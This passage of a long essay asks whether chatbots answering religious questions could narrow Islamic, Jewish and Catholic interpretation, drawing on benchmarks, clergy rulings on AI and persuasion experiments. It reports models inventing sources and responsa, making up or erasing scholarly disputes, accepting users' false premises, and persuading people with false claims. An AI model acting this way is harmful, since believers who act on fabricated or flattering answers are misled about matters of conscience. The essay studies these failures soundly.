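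Reducing errors by retrieving source passages can make a model even more likely to give one answer to a disputed question. A typical retrieval system scores the passages in its library by how closely they match the question and gives the model the top few. It does not search for passages that contradict the top result, and if the library comes from one institution, it may not contain any.

The Jordanian board's 2009 resolution on rain, for example, allows both pairs of prayers and attributes this to the majority of Sunni scholars, naming the Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis. It does not mention the Hanafis. It also blurs a difference among the three schools it names, since according to Prothom Alo and An-Najah, the Malikis and Hanbalis allow only the evening pair. The board had a decent reason to write this way, because it was giving imams a rule to apply, with four conditions and an instruction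 that worshippers should not argue with the imam about the rain.

A chatbot that retrieved this resolution would tell users that three schools allow both pairs, and it would cite an official source. A chatbot that retrieved fatwa 3489, from Jordan's fatwa department, would presumably give the fuller account. Muftis had reduced the disagreement to one answer before any model was involved, to keep the evening at the mosque orderly. But the board was ruling for Jordan's mosques, and a chatbot can repeat its ruling to a Hanafi in Lahore.

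### Not knowing and disagreeing

A careful jurist who is unsure says so. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge, and they tested whether models could also admit when they are unsure. On a tenth of their questions, 48 in each language, they told the three strongest models to answer "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail if they didn't. A stricter prompt warned that the person asking would also go to prison.

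The results depended too much on the language of the question. Under the milder prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined about 90 per cent of the Arabic questions and got almost none wrong, but in English it declined only 20 per cent and got about 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o never declined in English and was wrong about 45 per cent of the time. Under the stricter prompt, Fanar declined 84 per cent of the questions in Arabic and 4 per cent in English. With 48 questions, each answer counts for about two percentage points, so small differences mean little, but these are large. A model that reliably declines questions it can't answer correctly should do so in either language.

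Having a model decline to answer when it is uncertain would not solve the problem of disputed questions, even if it worked well. Suppose a model gives "permitted" and "not permitted" equal probability. If its training data contained very little about the question, it should decline to answer. If the data contained a great deal of Shafi'i and Hanafi writing on the question, "I don't know" would be false, and the model should answer that the schools differ. The probabilities are the same in both cases. They can also mislead when they are not split, because a model trained on only one school's texts will give that school's answer a high probability even when other schools disagree.

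Some answers report disagreement that the tradition does not contain. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Mufti*, Noureddine Khadmi asked ChatGPT whether a Muslim woman may marry a non-Muslim man, and it replied that some jurists allow this if he is a Jew or a Christian. The classical schools all forbid it, although a few modern writers dissent. By contrast, a model in Amer's test said it was entirely forbidden for a Muslim man to marry a Jewish or Christian woman, which the Qur'an expressly allows, though some jurists have reservations. A model can easily produce the phrase "some jurists", so a test that merely counted such phrases would reward invented disputes.

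*Chat GPMufti*, from the American think tank CSIS, reported that ChatGPT declined to issue fatwas. But ChatGPT answered when Khadmi asked whether something was permissible, so the refusal may have depended on the word "fatwa" or on the version of the model. For a believer deciding what to do, there is little difference between a fatwa and a confident statement of what Islam permits.

### What the Islamic law tests measure

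*IslamicLegalBench*, published in February 2026, is broader than FiqhQA. Its 718 items draw on 38 legal texts from 1,200 years and cover seven schools, four Sunni and three Shia. The researchers gave nine models 13 kinds of task, from naming a book's author to applying a ruling by analogy to a new case. The best model was correct on 67.65 per cent of items and fabricated material on 21.25 per cent. Several models were correct on fewer than 35 per cent.

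The models did worse on tasks of middling difficulty than on the hardest ones. Middling tasks require exact knowledge, such as the full list of conditions for a valid contract, and the fabrication rate on them reached 73 per cent. The hardest tasks, which include comparing the schools, leave room for general reasoning and long answers, and the researchers think these made the models look more competent than they were. Still, the models could compare the schools when asked, which suggests that a model that gives one answer to an ordinary question may be leaving out others it could describe.

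Some items contained a false assumption, to test whether the models would correct it. Six of the nine models accepted the assumption more than 40 per cent of the time, and the worst accepted it 86 per cent of the time. Showing the models worked examples first made this slightly worse. When a model accepts a user's assumption about a disputed question, it hides the disagreement from that user. Someone who asks why rain never justifies joining prayers, for example, is likely to get reasons and no correction. But a Shafi'i and a Hanafi with opposite assumptions would each have their own view confirmed, so the difference between them would survive.

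Neither test measures how often a model hides a disagreement. *IslamicLegalBench* explicitly asks for comparisons in the questions that require them. FiqhQA may even penalise a model for volunteering a disagreement. Its abstention prompts asked for straightforward answers and for disagreement only within the named school, and Atif and colleagues acknowledge that an answer with extra, relevant information could lose marks. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, although it agreed with human graders fairly well in English and tolerably in Arabic.

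FiqhQA tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so error rates are probably lower today. It is less clear that better models would mention disagreement more often without being prompted. A model with fewer errors could still give a single answer, and that answer could be more accurate and more persuasive.

### Leaving religion out

A language model can also remove disagreement by giving only secular advice on a question about grief or marriage, which leaves out religious views altogether. The AllFaith benchmark, which Wingate and colleagues released in May 2026, tests for this using 150 questions, such as "How to practice forgiveness?", on 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model checks each answer for any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. On average, about 8 per cent of the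 answers contained one.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that Americans surveyed by the researchers expected religion to come up between 45 and 59 per cent of the time, depending on the topic, but models mentioned it only 5 to 16 per cent of the time. For grief, the figures were 59 and 16 per cent.

The gap between people and models is real but smaller than it looks. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most, so the benchmark exaggerates the difference by design. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, which is not quite what they would want from a chatbot, and the typical rating was "maybe". When asked the age of the universe, GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years, and the researchers counted the lack of any creation story as an omission. Another GPT-5.4 answer,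 on coping with past mistakes, got no credit even though it suggested a "spiritual advisor", which seems to count as a religious leader under the benchmark's own rule.

Wingate and colleagues observe that models readily recommend friends, teachers and therapists, but rarely a pastor or an imam. A developer could defend this secular default as restraint rather than bias. A chatbot usually does not know whether the person asking is a Baptist, a Hindu or an atheist, and an atheist who asks how to get over a heartbreak may not welcome a suggestion to pray. Wingate and colleagues grant most of this, do not claim that the models are biased against religion, and accept that a company may worry about seeming to proselytise. Restraint explains why a model would not recommend a particular faith, but not why it so rarely suggests religious support at all. It could add "or someone from your religious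 community, if you have one" without assuming that the user is religious or favouring any faith.

The secular default counts both against and for the claim that AI could freeze interpretation. A model that leaves religion out cannot entrench one reading of scripture, but it can reduce the number of questions that reach clergy. A widow who gets good advice about grief that doesn't mention her rabbi may not think to call him.

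Models do not treat religions alike when users bring them up. Israelsen and colleagues gave 20 models a prompt in which a lifelong member of one religion feels drawn to another and asks for thoughts. They covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious identities. GPT-5.4 rated each of the 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its ratings agreed closely with those of six people on a sample of 28 replies. For each identity, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between the average rating for joining and the average for leaving, then averaged these differences over all 14. A model that treated joining and leaving alike would score zero, but all 20 models scored above zero.

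On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Israelsen and colleagues do not call this bias, because there can be good reasons for it. Some religions do not seek converts, and some are hard to leave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discouraged a Jewish user from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses partly by citing former members' accounts of leaving, as a friend might.

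The differences between models matter more for the feedback loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, and the others tended to encourage it. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training accounts for much of this, since the models probably learned from broadly similar text. This fits Fortier and colleagues' results if early training makes each model repeat itself and later training affects which way it leans, though neither study tested the combination. Either way, people using different models would get different advice, but so many use ChatGPT that the variety is limited.

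### How to test for collapse

A direct test could start with questions from FiqhQA, which records whether the schools agree or disagree on each one. One entry concerns the funeral prayer for somebody whose body is elsewhere, which the Shafi'is and Hanbalis prescribe and the Hanafis and Malikis do not. The tester would remove the name of the school from each question and put it to a model 50 times, as Fortier and colleagues did with their questions. Human jurists would then record which positions each answer mentions, whether it attributes them correctly and which one, if any, it recommends. Scoring the attributions separately would distinguish errors from answers that leave out the disagreement.

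The effective number of positions measures how widely recommendations are spread. It is 1/(*p₁*² + *p₂*² + …), where *p₁* is the share of answers that recommend the first position, *p₂* the share that recommend the second, and so on. It equals 1 when every answer recommends the same position and rises as the answers spread out. On combining prayers in rain, the four schools hold three positions: neither pair, the evening pair only, or both. Counting each school equally gives shares of a quarter, a half and a quarter, for an effective number of about 2.7. A model that recommended the evening pair 48 times out of 50 and both pairs twice would score about 1.1.

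If the test included questions on which the schools agree, it would catch a model that reports disputes everywhere. Asking the questions in Turkish and Indonesian, or as users who mention living in Istanbul or Jakarta, would show whether the answers follow local practice, which is mostly Hanafi in Turkey and Shafi'i in Indonesia. Muftis also simplify, so putting the same questions to fifty of them would give a fairer comparison than the textbooks do. Weighting each model by its number of users would then give a rough picture of the answers believers as a whole receive.

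The tester should also ask a follow-up question after each answer. A model might list all four schools' positions on joining prayers in the rain and then, when the user types "so can I join them or not?", give everybody the same school's position.

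## What a mufti, priest or rabbi does beyond giving an answer

A mufti who is asked "so can I join them or not?" may first need to ask a question himself, such as how the person's mosque handles rainy evenings. Much of the case for human guidance rests on exchanges like this, since a good book can also supply an answer. Believers have a reason to keep seeing clergy for whatever chatbots cannot take over, which weakens the feedback loop.

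### A consultation, step by step

A husband might tell a mufti that he said three times during a quarrel that he was divorcing his wife, and ask whether they are still married. Under Islamic law, a man can take his wife back after a first or second divorce. After a third, the couple may not remarry unless she has married someone else and that marriage has ended.

The mufti first has to find out the man's exact words, because a threat to divorce is not a divorce, and whether he had divorced his wife before. He must also find out how angry the man was, because most jurists hold that a divorce spoken in anger is valid unless the man was so enraged that he no longer knew what he was saying. He may want to hear the wife's account. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, adds that a question about marriage may have years of disagreement or money trouble behind it, and that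 the couple may need mediation before anybody applies a ruling.

The mufti also has to judge the person asking. The usual proof is a hadith, which Prothom Alo cites from Abu Dawud's collection, in which the Prophet let an old man kiss his wife while fasting but not a young one. In a version in Ahmad ibn Hanbal's collection, the Prophet explains that an old man can control himself. Kissing does not itself break the fast, but sex does, so both men were under the same rule, to avoid what would probably lead them to break it. A kiss was more likely to lead the young man to do so.

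Later jurists wrote in their books that a fasting person may kiss if he is confident of his self-control. A chatbot can easily repeat this rule, but it leaves the young man to decide whether he meets the condition, and he may be the person least able to judge. However, a chatbot could ask his age, which seems to have been the deciding fact.

Next the mufti chooses among opinions that the tradition permits. The four Sunni schools traditionally count a triple divorce pronounced in one sitting as three. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Taymiyya counted it as one, and Egyptian law has done the same since 1929. Whether a couple is still married may therefore depend on which view the mufti adopts. Rabbis make similar choices. Moses Isserles, whose notes accompany the *Shulchan Aruch*, relied on some lenient opinions when a strict one would cause serious loss. A rabbi might therefore permit a chicken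 of doubtful kosher status to a poor family that needs it for the Sabbath, but not to a rich one.

A mufti's choice among the schools' opinions has limits. Hanafi jurists let an adult woman marry without a guardian, and Maliki jurists do not require witnesses at the contract itself, but no school accepts a marriage with neither. ‘Ayyad warns that an AI answer may combine opinions from different schools in this way and reach a conclusion that no qualified scholar would endorse.

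A mufti sometimes declines to rule. Prothom Alo retells a story about Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school. A man who had travelled for six months put a question to him, and Malik replied, "I do not know." When the man asked what he should tell his people, Malik told him to say that Malik did not know. Chatbots can decline too. Gemini declined most of the Arabic questions in FiqhQA's abstention test when its instructions required certainty, so Prothom Alo overstates the contrast when it describes machines as never hesitating. But nobody had instructed Malik to be cautious, and he was facing a disappointed traveller. Preference training probably makes it harder for a chatbot to disappoint someone like that.

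A mufti who issues a ruling takes responsibility for it. According to a hadith that Prothom Alo cites, the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge falls on the person who gave it. Al-Nawawi records a related opinion that a qualified mufti whose ruling contradicts decisive evidence must pay for the loss it causes, but an unqualified one need not, because the questioner was careless in asking him. The opinion fits chatbots uncomfortably well, since it would leave the loss with the user. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026) reports that Ayu Purwarianti, an AI specialist at the Bandung Institute of Technology, likewise holds that responsibility for using AI's information falls first on the user.

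The mufti can also follow up. He may see the husband at Friday prayers, learn that the quarrel has restarted, and ask each family to appoint an arbiter, as the Qur'an recommends for couples close to separating. He may discover that his advice was bad. He also learns what problems people nearby have, which matters for new rulings.

### Local rabbis, local custom and second opinions

Under Jewish law, a community's rabbi is its *mara de-atra*, the master of the place, and his rulings govern practice there even if a greater scholar elsewhere disagrees. According to the Talmud, people in the town of Rabbi Yose the Galilean ate poultry with milk, which other rabbis forbade and observant Jews everywhere now avoid.

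Custom can also be binding. Ashkenazi Jews traditionally avoid rice at Passover, while many Sephardi Jews, whose ancestors came from Spain and Portugal, eat it. Under the Mishnah, the rabbinic code of about the year 200, a traveller must keep the stricter customs of both the place he left and the place he has reached. A chatbot can describe both customs about rice, but to tell someone which one to follow, it needs information about their family and perhaps their synagogue.

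The Talmud forbids a person who has received a prohibition from one rabbi to seek permission from another. Some medieval commentators said the rule protects the first rabbi's honour. Others said the questioner accepts the ruling by asking for it and is then bound by it. Isserles softened the rule by allowing a second inquiry if the questioner mentions the first rabbi's answer, but the second rabbi cannot overturn a prohibition merely because he weighs the arguments differently.

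Chatbot users face no comparable restraint. Nobody owes a machine honour, and rabbis would presumably say that a chatbot cannot issue a ruling for anyone to accept. The user can ask again in a new conversation, describing the problem a little more sympathetically. This would weaken rabbis' authority, but it wouldn't push everyone towards one answer, because people want permission for different things.

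Some people now consult ChatGPT before their rabbi. In *Our Alternative To AI*, published in the American Haredi newspaper Yated Ne'eman, a rabbi describes callers who begin, "Rebbi, ChatGPT says… What do you say?" Such callers used to cite Moshe Feinstein, the leading American authority on Jewish law in the last century, against the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard commentary on daily law. One acquaintance gave him an AI-written responsum with 13 sources, all invented. He finds this alarming, but these callers still reached a rabbi who could correct them. If the feedback loop took hold, they would stop calling him.

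### Absolution and discernment

A Catholic who has sinned gravely needs absolution, the forgiveness of sins that a priest pronounces in confession. Under the Church's canon law, only a priest can give it, and he normally needs authorisation from a bishop. He acts as both judge and physician. He may ask questions, must fit the penance to the sins and the penitent's condition, and can refuse or postpone absolution if the person shows no intention of changing. He must keep the confession secret. The absolution offered by Catholic Answers' chatbot "Father Justin" was therefore void, however sensible the chatbot's advice. The Vatican's communications council stated in 2002 that there are no sacraments on the internet, which also rules out absolution by a human priest on a video call.

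This gives Catholics a reason to see a priest even with the best possible chatbot, though the reason may not be strong in practice. In a 2008 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Applied Research in the Apostolate, about three-quarters of American Catholics said they confessed less than once a year or never.

Priests also judge cases that the general rule does not settle. The Church normally bars divorced Catholics from communion if they have remarried without an annulment and live with the new spouse. In *Amoris Laetitia* (2016), Pope Francis asked priests to consider such cases individually, and suggested in a footnote that the help they offer could sometimes include the sacraments. Bishops in the Buenos Aires region took this to open communion to some couples, while Poland's bishops maintained that the doctrine had not changed. A priest has to find out, for example, whether the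 couple have young children and whether they could realistically separate. A chatbot would have to ask the same questions, and also which diocese the couple live in.

### What religious authorities say about AI

Besides its ruling on AI and the Qur'an, Egypt's Dar al-Ifta has issued one that bears more directly on consultations. *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* answers a person who often puts questions of Islamic law to several AI applications and asks whether this is allowed. The Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, carries ‘Ayyad's name and is dated 22 September 2025.

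‘Ayyad argues that using AI is permissible in itself and that the ruling on any particular use follows the ruling on its purpose. He writes that a mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, honest, of sound mind and able to derive rulings, among other things. He argues that AI applications fall short because their answers may be wrong or contradictory, they follow no sound method, and they cannot assess the information a questioner supplies. He adds that rulings based on custom must change when the custom changes, and quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, who called it ignorance to keep applying the old ones. He concludes that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa.

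The ruling's reasons differ in how long they will last. Better software would not make a program a legally accountable Muslim. But the conclusion rests on the claim that no program matches the flexibility of a qualified human, and the Arabic text adds "until now". The other objections are about quality, which could improve. A believer could reasonably take the ruling to mean that AI will never be a mufti, or that the question is worth asking again in five years.

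‘Ayyad's article on families is gentler. He does not think a teenager necessarily does wrong by asking a chatbot about religion, and he recommends AI for finding sources, comparing scholars' opinions and preparing a question before seeing a scholar. For a serious personal or family matter, he advises going to a qualified person next. The article is consistent with the fatwa if the fatwa objects to relying on AI rather than to consulting it. Jordan's fatwa department goes further and considers AI praiseworthy when a mufti directly supervises it, according to Prothom Alo.

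Indonesia's religious affairs ministry takes a similar view. Muchlis M. Hanafi, its director of Islamic information, told Republika that Islamic learning involves context, method and wisdom in applying texts, and that technology cannot fully replace these. He said people who need a fatwa should go to scholars and institutions with the authority to give one. Layli, a blogger who relays his remarks, goes further, arguing that AI isn't a trustworthy source of information. She also worries that a platform under state supervision would give answers filtered to suit state policy.

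Pope Leo XIV has spoken mainly about priests' own use of AI. In *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) urged them not to prepare homilies with it. One of his reasons was that a mind, like a muscle, wastes away without exercise. Another was that a homily shares the priest's faith with a particular parish, and "AI will never be able to share the faith". His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) argued that technology takes on the characteristics of its makers. If so, a parishioner who asks a chatbot for advice is also indirectly influenced by the company that built it.

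Rabbis disagree more openly. The Skver Hasidim of New York banned AI as a "window into heresy", according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, which relays a Times of Israel report. Chabad, another Hasidic movement, asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot on rabbinic literature, which he intends mainly for study. The Haredi newspaper Yated Ne'eman considers even putting the question to ChatGPT an insult to the Torah. Aharon Harel, who heads a yeshiva, uses AI almost every day, but he says in Israel National News' *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* that it "gets half the things right" and has referred him to responsa that do not exist.

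Harel divides a rabbi's work into providing information, deciding between opinions, applying the law and developing new rulings. He accepts AI's help with information if someone checks the books, but refuses to let it decide between opinions. He thinks it can start the discussion of new or complex cases, and gives the example of a question he had received that week and could not find in the *Shulchan Aruch*. AI gave him a useful direction, and he then studied the earlier authorities and consulted another rabbi.

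### What a machine lacks in principle, and what it lacks so far

| Function | What stands in the way | Could a better system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the law and listing opinions | Errors and invented sources | Yes, and current systems partly do |
| Establishing the facts | It hears one person's typed account | Largely, by asking more questions |
| Knowing the person and local custom | It depends on what users disclose | Partly, as systems remember more |
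| Choosing among permitted opinions | Authorities reserve the choice for qualified people | It might choose well, but without authority |
| Issuing a fatwa or halakhic ruling | A mufti must be an accountable Muslim; Jewish law requires human scholars | No |
| Absolving sins | Only a priest can | No |
| Bearing religious responsibility | It cannot sin or fear God | No, though a person could sign for it |
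| Following up | It rarely contacts the user or the family | Partly |

Daniel Mann, a rabbi who answers questions for the Eretz Hemdah institute in Jerusalem, makes the clearest argument in principle for leaving rulings to people. In *AI for Halacha*, Mann (2026) accepts that machines might someday surpass people in memory, analysis and even the application of Jewish law. He would still want a person to rule, because Deuteronomy sends hard cases to human judges and, in the Talmud, their process outweighs a divine omen. In the Talmudic story, rabbis are arguing about the purity of an oven when a voice from heaven announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could not settle a case just by being very accurate.

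Mann restricts this argument to actual rulings, which are needed for new questions, conflicting considerations and personal sensitivities. He expects people to trust future AI when they have merely forgotten a clear law, just as they have always asked a knowledgeable friend. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, a sheet of sources, includes a text that draws the line more sharply. In that text, a student who states whose opinion the law follows is not ruling, because a ruling decides a case that has actually come before him. A chatbot could always stay on the permitted side of that line by discussing the law in general and leaving users to apply it to themselves.

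Islamic law leaves a similar gap. A man can combine his evening prayers without a mufti's signature if he believes it is allowed. The rules about who may issue a fatwa determine whether a chatbot's answer counts as one, but they don't stop him from acting on it. In 2025 Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University informally surveyed American ultra-Orthodox Jews, and NEWSru.co.il reports that 94 per cent of respondents used AI at least weekly and two-thirds asked it about Jewish law. An informal survey probably attracts people who are comfortable with technology, so the true shares may be much lower, but some people whose rabbis deny AI any authority clearly consult it anyway.

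A cleric's role can also become a formality. Harel asks what would remain of a rabbi's work if he merely passed on answers that AI had written. A mufti who approved two hundred AI drafts a day would meet every condition in ‘Ayyad's list and carry the responsibility, but he would have assessed hardly any of the people asking. Leo XIV's warning about homilies raises the same problem. If thousands of priests drafted their sermons with one model, Catholics could hear much the same interpretation everywhere, even if they never consulted a chatbot themselves. Keeping a human in charge protects local judgement only if the human exercises it. This also matters for *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), a responsum that the American Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none. It concludes that AI may help people make momentous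 decisions but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

In practice, AI systems may acquire much of what they lack. ChatGPT already had the information that Tawheed Khan, the hospital administrator in Leeds, was a Hanafi. A chatbot with years of his conversations might hold more detail about his life than an imam with six hundred worshippers can remember. But it would have only what Khan chose to type, whereas an imam may also notice that Khan has stopped coming to the mosque, or hear from Khan's brother that Khan is drinking.

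Spiritual qualities are harder to classify. Brand's *Can Artificial Intelligence Pasken?* summarises interviews with four ultra-Orthodox rabbis, who doubt that AI can replace them partly because it lacks divine guidance. A believer will count that as a difference in principle, and an outsider cannot test it. Harel's fear of misleading people is easier to observe. "I am afraid of saying something incorrect," he said, and the fear presumably makes him check his answers. A developer could train a model to check as carefully, although Harel would deny that this was reverence.

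### When clergy are absent, bad or distant

This flattering account of clergy comes mostly from clergy themselves. In *Can AI Replace Rabbis*, on Chabad's website, a rabbi jokes that asking him this question is like asking an employee about automating his job. Many believers do not have an adviser as patient and learned as the one these statements describe.

Some believers have no cleric to ask. The Catholic Church has roughly one priest for every 3,400 members, and bishops at the 2019 synod on the Amazon reported that some communities wait months or even years for a visit. For them the alternative to a chatbot may be a neighbour's guess. Malik's visitor had travelled for six months and still went home without an answer. Dar al-Ifta partly remedies this by publishing its site in eight languages, including Hausa and Pashto, and accepting questions by telephone and email. But a mufti in Cairo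 who answers a Hausa speaker in Kano has standing and is accountable, yet doesn't know much about Kano.

Others have an adviser who is ignorant, partisan or dangerous. Egypt's president appoints the Grand Mufti, so Layli's worry about state-filtered answers also applies to muftis. An independent commission estimated in 2021 that Catholic clergy had abused about 216,000 children in France since 1950. The local knowledge that makes a good rabbi valuable can also do harm. A woman who asks whether she may leave a violent husband may be talking to her husband's friend, and a chatbot that has never met either of them might well give her better advice. A bad imam mostly affects his own congregation, while a fault in ChatGPT reaches millions, but that difference does not help a person who cannot leave the congregation.

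Shame keeps people away from good clergy too, as the traditions have long recognised. Ali, the Prophet's son-in-law, was too embarrassed to ask him about a bodily discharge and had a friend ask instead. Canon law requires churches to provide confessionals with a fixed grille, so that penitents can stay unseen. A chatbot can help someone put a humiliating question into words, and ‘Ayyad approves of using one to prepare to consult a scholar. But the conversation is less private than it feels. A priest who betrays a confession is automatically excommunicated, whereas a company may store the chat and a court can order it to hand over the record.

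The strongest objection to the contrast between clergy and machines is that religious advice had become impersonal long before ChatGPT. Muftis answered strangers by telephone and online, and people read fatwas on websites that were written for someone else. Rabbis had long sent responsa by letter, but often a local rabbi had described the case to a greater scholar and then applied the reply to someone he knew. On a fatwa website, no local cleric does this, and readers apply the ruling themselves.

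A chatbot is in some ways better than such a website, because it can ask the young man how old he is. If websites had already drawn questions away from neighbourhood imams, chatbots may take few more. But a mufti on the telephone can also ask the man's age, and he can rule, refuse to rule and take responsibility for the result. Anyone who switches from the telephone service to a chatbot loses that, even if the mufti never knew their name.

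## How AI answers change what people believe

A husband who asks ChatGPT whether a triple divorce counts as one may believe the answer, doubt it or take it to a mufti. The feedback loop depends on many people like him believing it. There seems to be no randomised trial of whether a chatbot's answers change religious belief, so the evidence comes from experiments on moral dilemmas, politics, conspiracy theories and essay-writing. In most of them, people's views moved towards what a model told them, but few researchers checked whether the change lasted.

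### Moral advice from a machine

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were in favor and others against. They then showed each participant one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the milder version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the harsher version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

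People shifted towards whichever answer they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority's view. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. Four-fifths of participants thought they would have judged the same way without the advice. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was, so it may overstate the effect on people who skim.

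The study fits poorly with the claim that AI could freeze interpretation. Participants adopted the model's view, but the model had no settled view, so it pushed them in different directions. Newer models may have more settled views. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two classic dilemmas became more utilitarian (readier to sacrifice one person for several) from one version to the next. If newer models also answer more consistently, they will push more people the same way.

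In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas, which are closer than trolley problems to what people ask a rabbi. One was whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after discovering that it would fetch $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each dilemma. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Advice favouring self-interest made answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than advice favouring the uncle. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI but followed both equally.

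In the second study, 490 people first tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance to somebody whose teammates were not doing their share. Participants rated it very badly, but when it later gave sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a used car, they moved towards that advice about as much as people who had seen the helpful version. A third study found that recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none, though absurd reasons may have put people off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge a model's answers one at a time and defer to those that look good enough.

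They find this worrying, because someone who defers does not come to understand the matter himself. Deference is more accepted in religious traditions. Islamic law lets a layman follow a jurist without weighing the evidence, a practice called *taqlid*, provided the jurist is qualified. AdviceAI's users deferred in much the same way, but without requiring their adviser to be qualified.

Other studies also find that people follow a machine's advice even when they trust it less than a human's. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties rather than consequences. Much religious advice appeals to duties. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports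 two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice had roughly as much influence as an expert's. It did not sway every decision, particularly those that rested on negative emotions. Both advisers had more influence on people who were more afraid of being wrong. These people might include scrupulous believers who keep wondering whether their prayers were valid.

None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a cleric whom the participant knew. Participants in the first study were given only the philosopher's name and degree, while a believer may be comparing ChatGPT with the imam who buried his father. The closest test of machines against clergy involved robots. Zheng and Law cite 2023 work by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, conducted partly in a Buddhist and a Taoist temple, which suggests that robot preachers weaken religious commitment. But people may not apply the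 same standard to a machine when they type a private question.

### Persuasion and what remains of it

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, three on political attitudes and one on charitable giving. In the political experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in rating compared with people who had a non-political chat with ChatGPT.

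| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart. One rabbi received an AI-written responsum with 13 invented sources, and these findings suggest it might persuade a layman as well as a genuine one.

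These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the experiment on giving, people who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group did, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

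Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a model argued against a conspiracy theory using the participant's own written reasons for believing it, in three-round conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes. According to Landes and colleagues, belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found a similar effect whether the researchers presented the model as an AI or as a human expert. Two months is much less than ten, so these results are compatible with the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

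In all of these persuasion experiments, the model was told to change people's minds, whereas ChatGPT has no such instructions when someone asks about prayer. But the participants hadn't asked for the arguments they got, while a believer who asks whether something is permitted wants an answer and may well intend to act on it. The advice experiments are probably the better guide to that situation.

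### Writing with a model

People also use models to write, and later models may learn from what believers and clergy write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had steered to argue for one side. These writers were about twice as likely as unaided ones to argue the assistant's side. In a survey straight afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those without an assistant.

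The assistant shifted participants' opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half its effect on their posts (about 0.5), so people wrote things that they only partly came to believe. The study did not measure their opinions again later. Few participants noticed the steering, and even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

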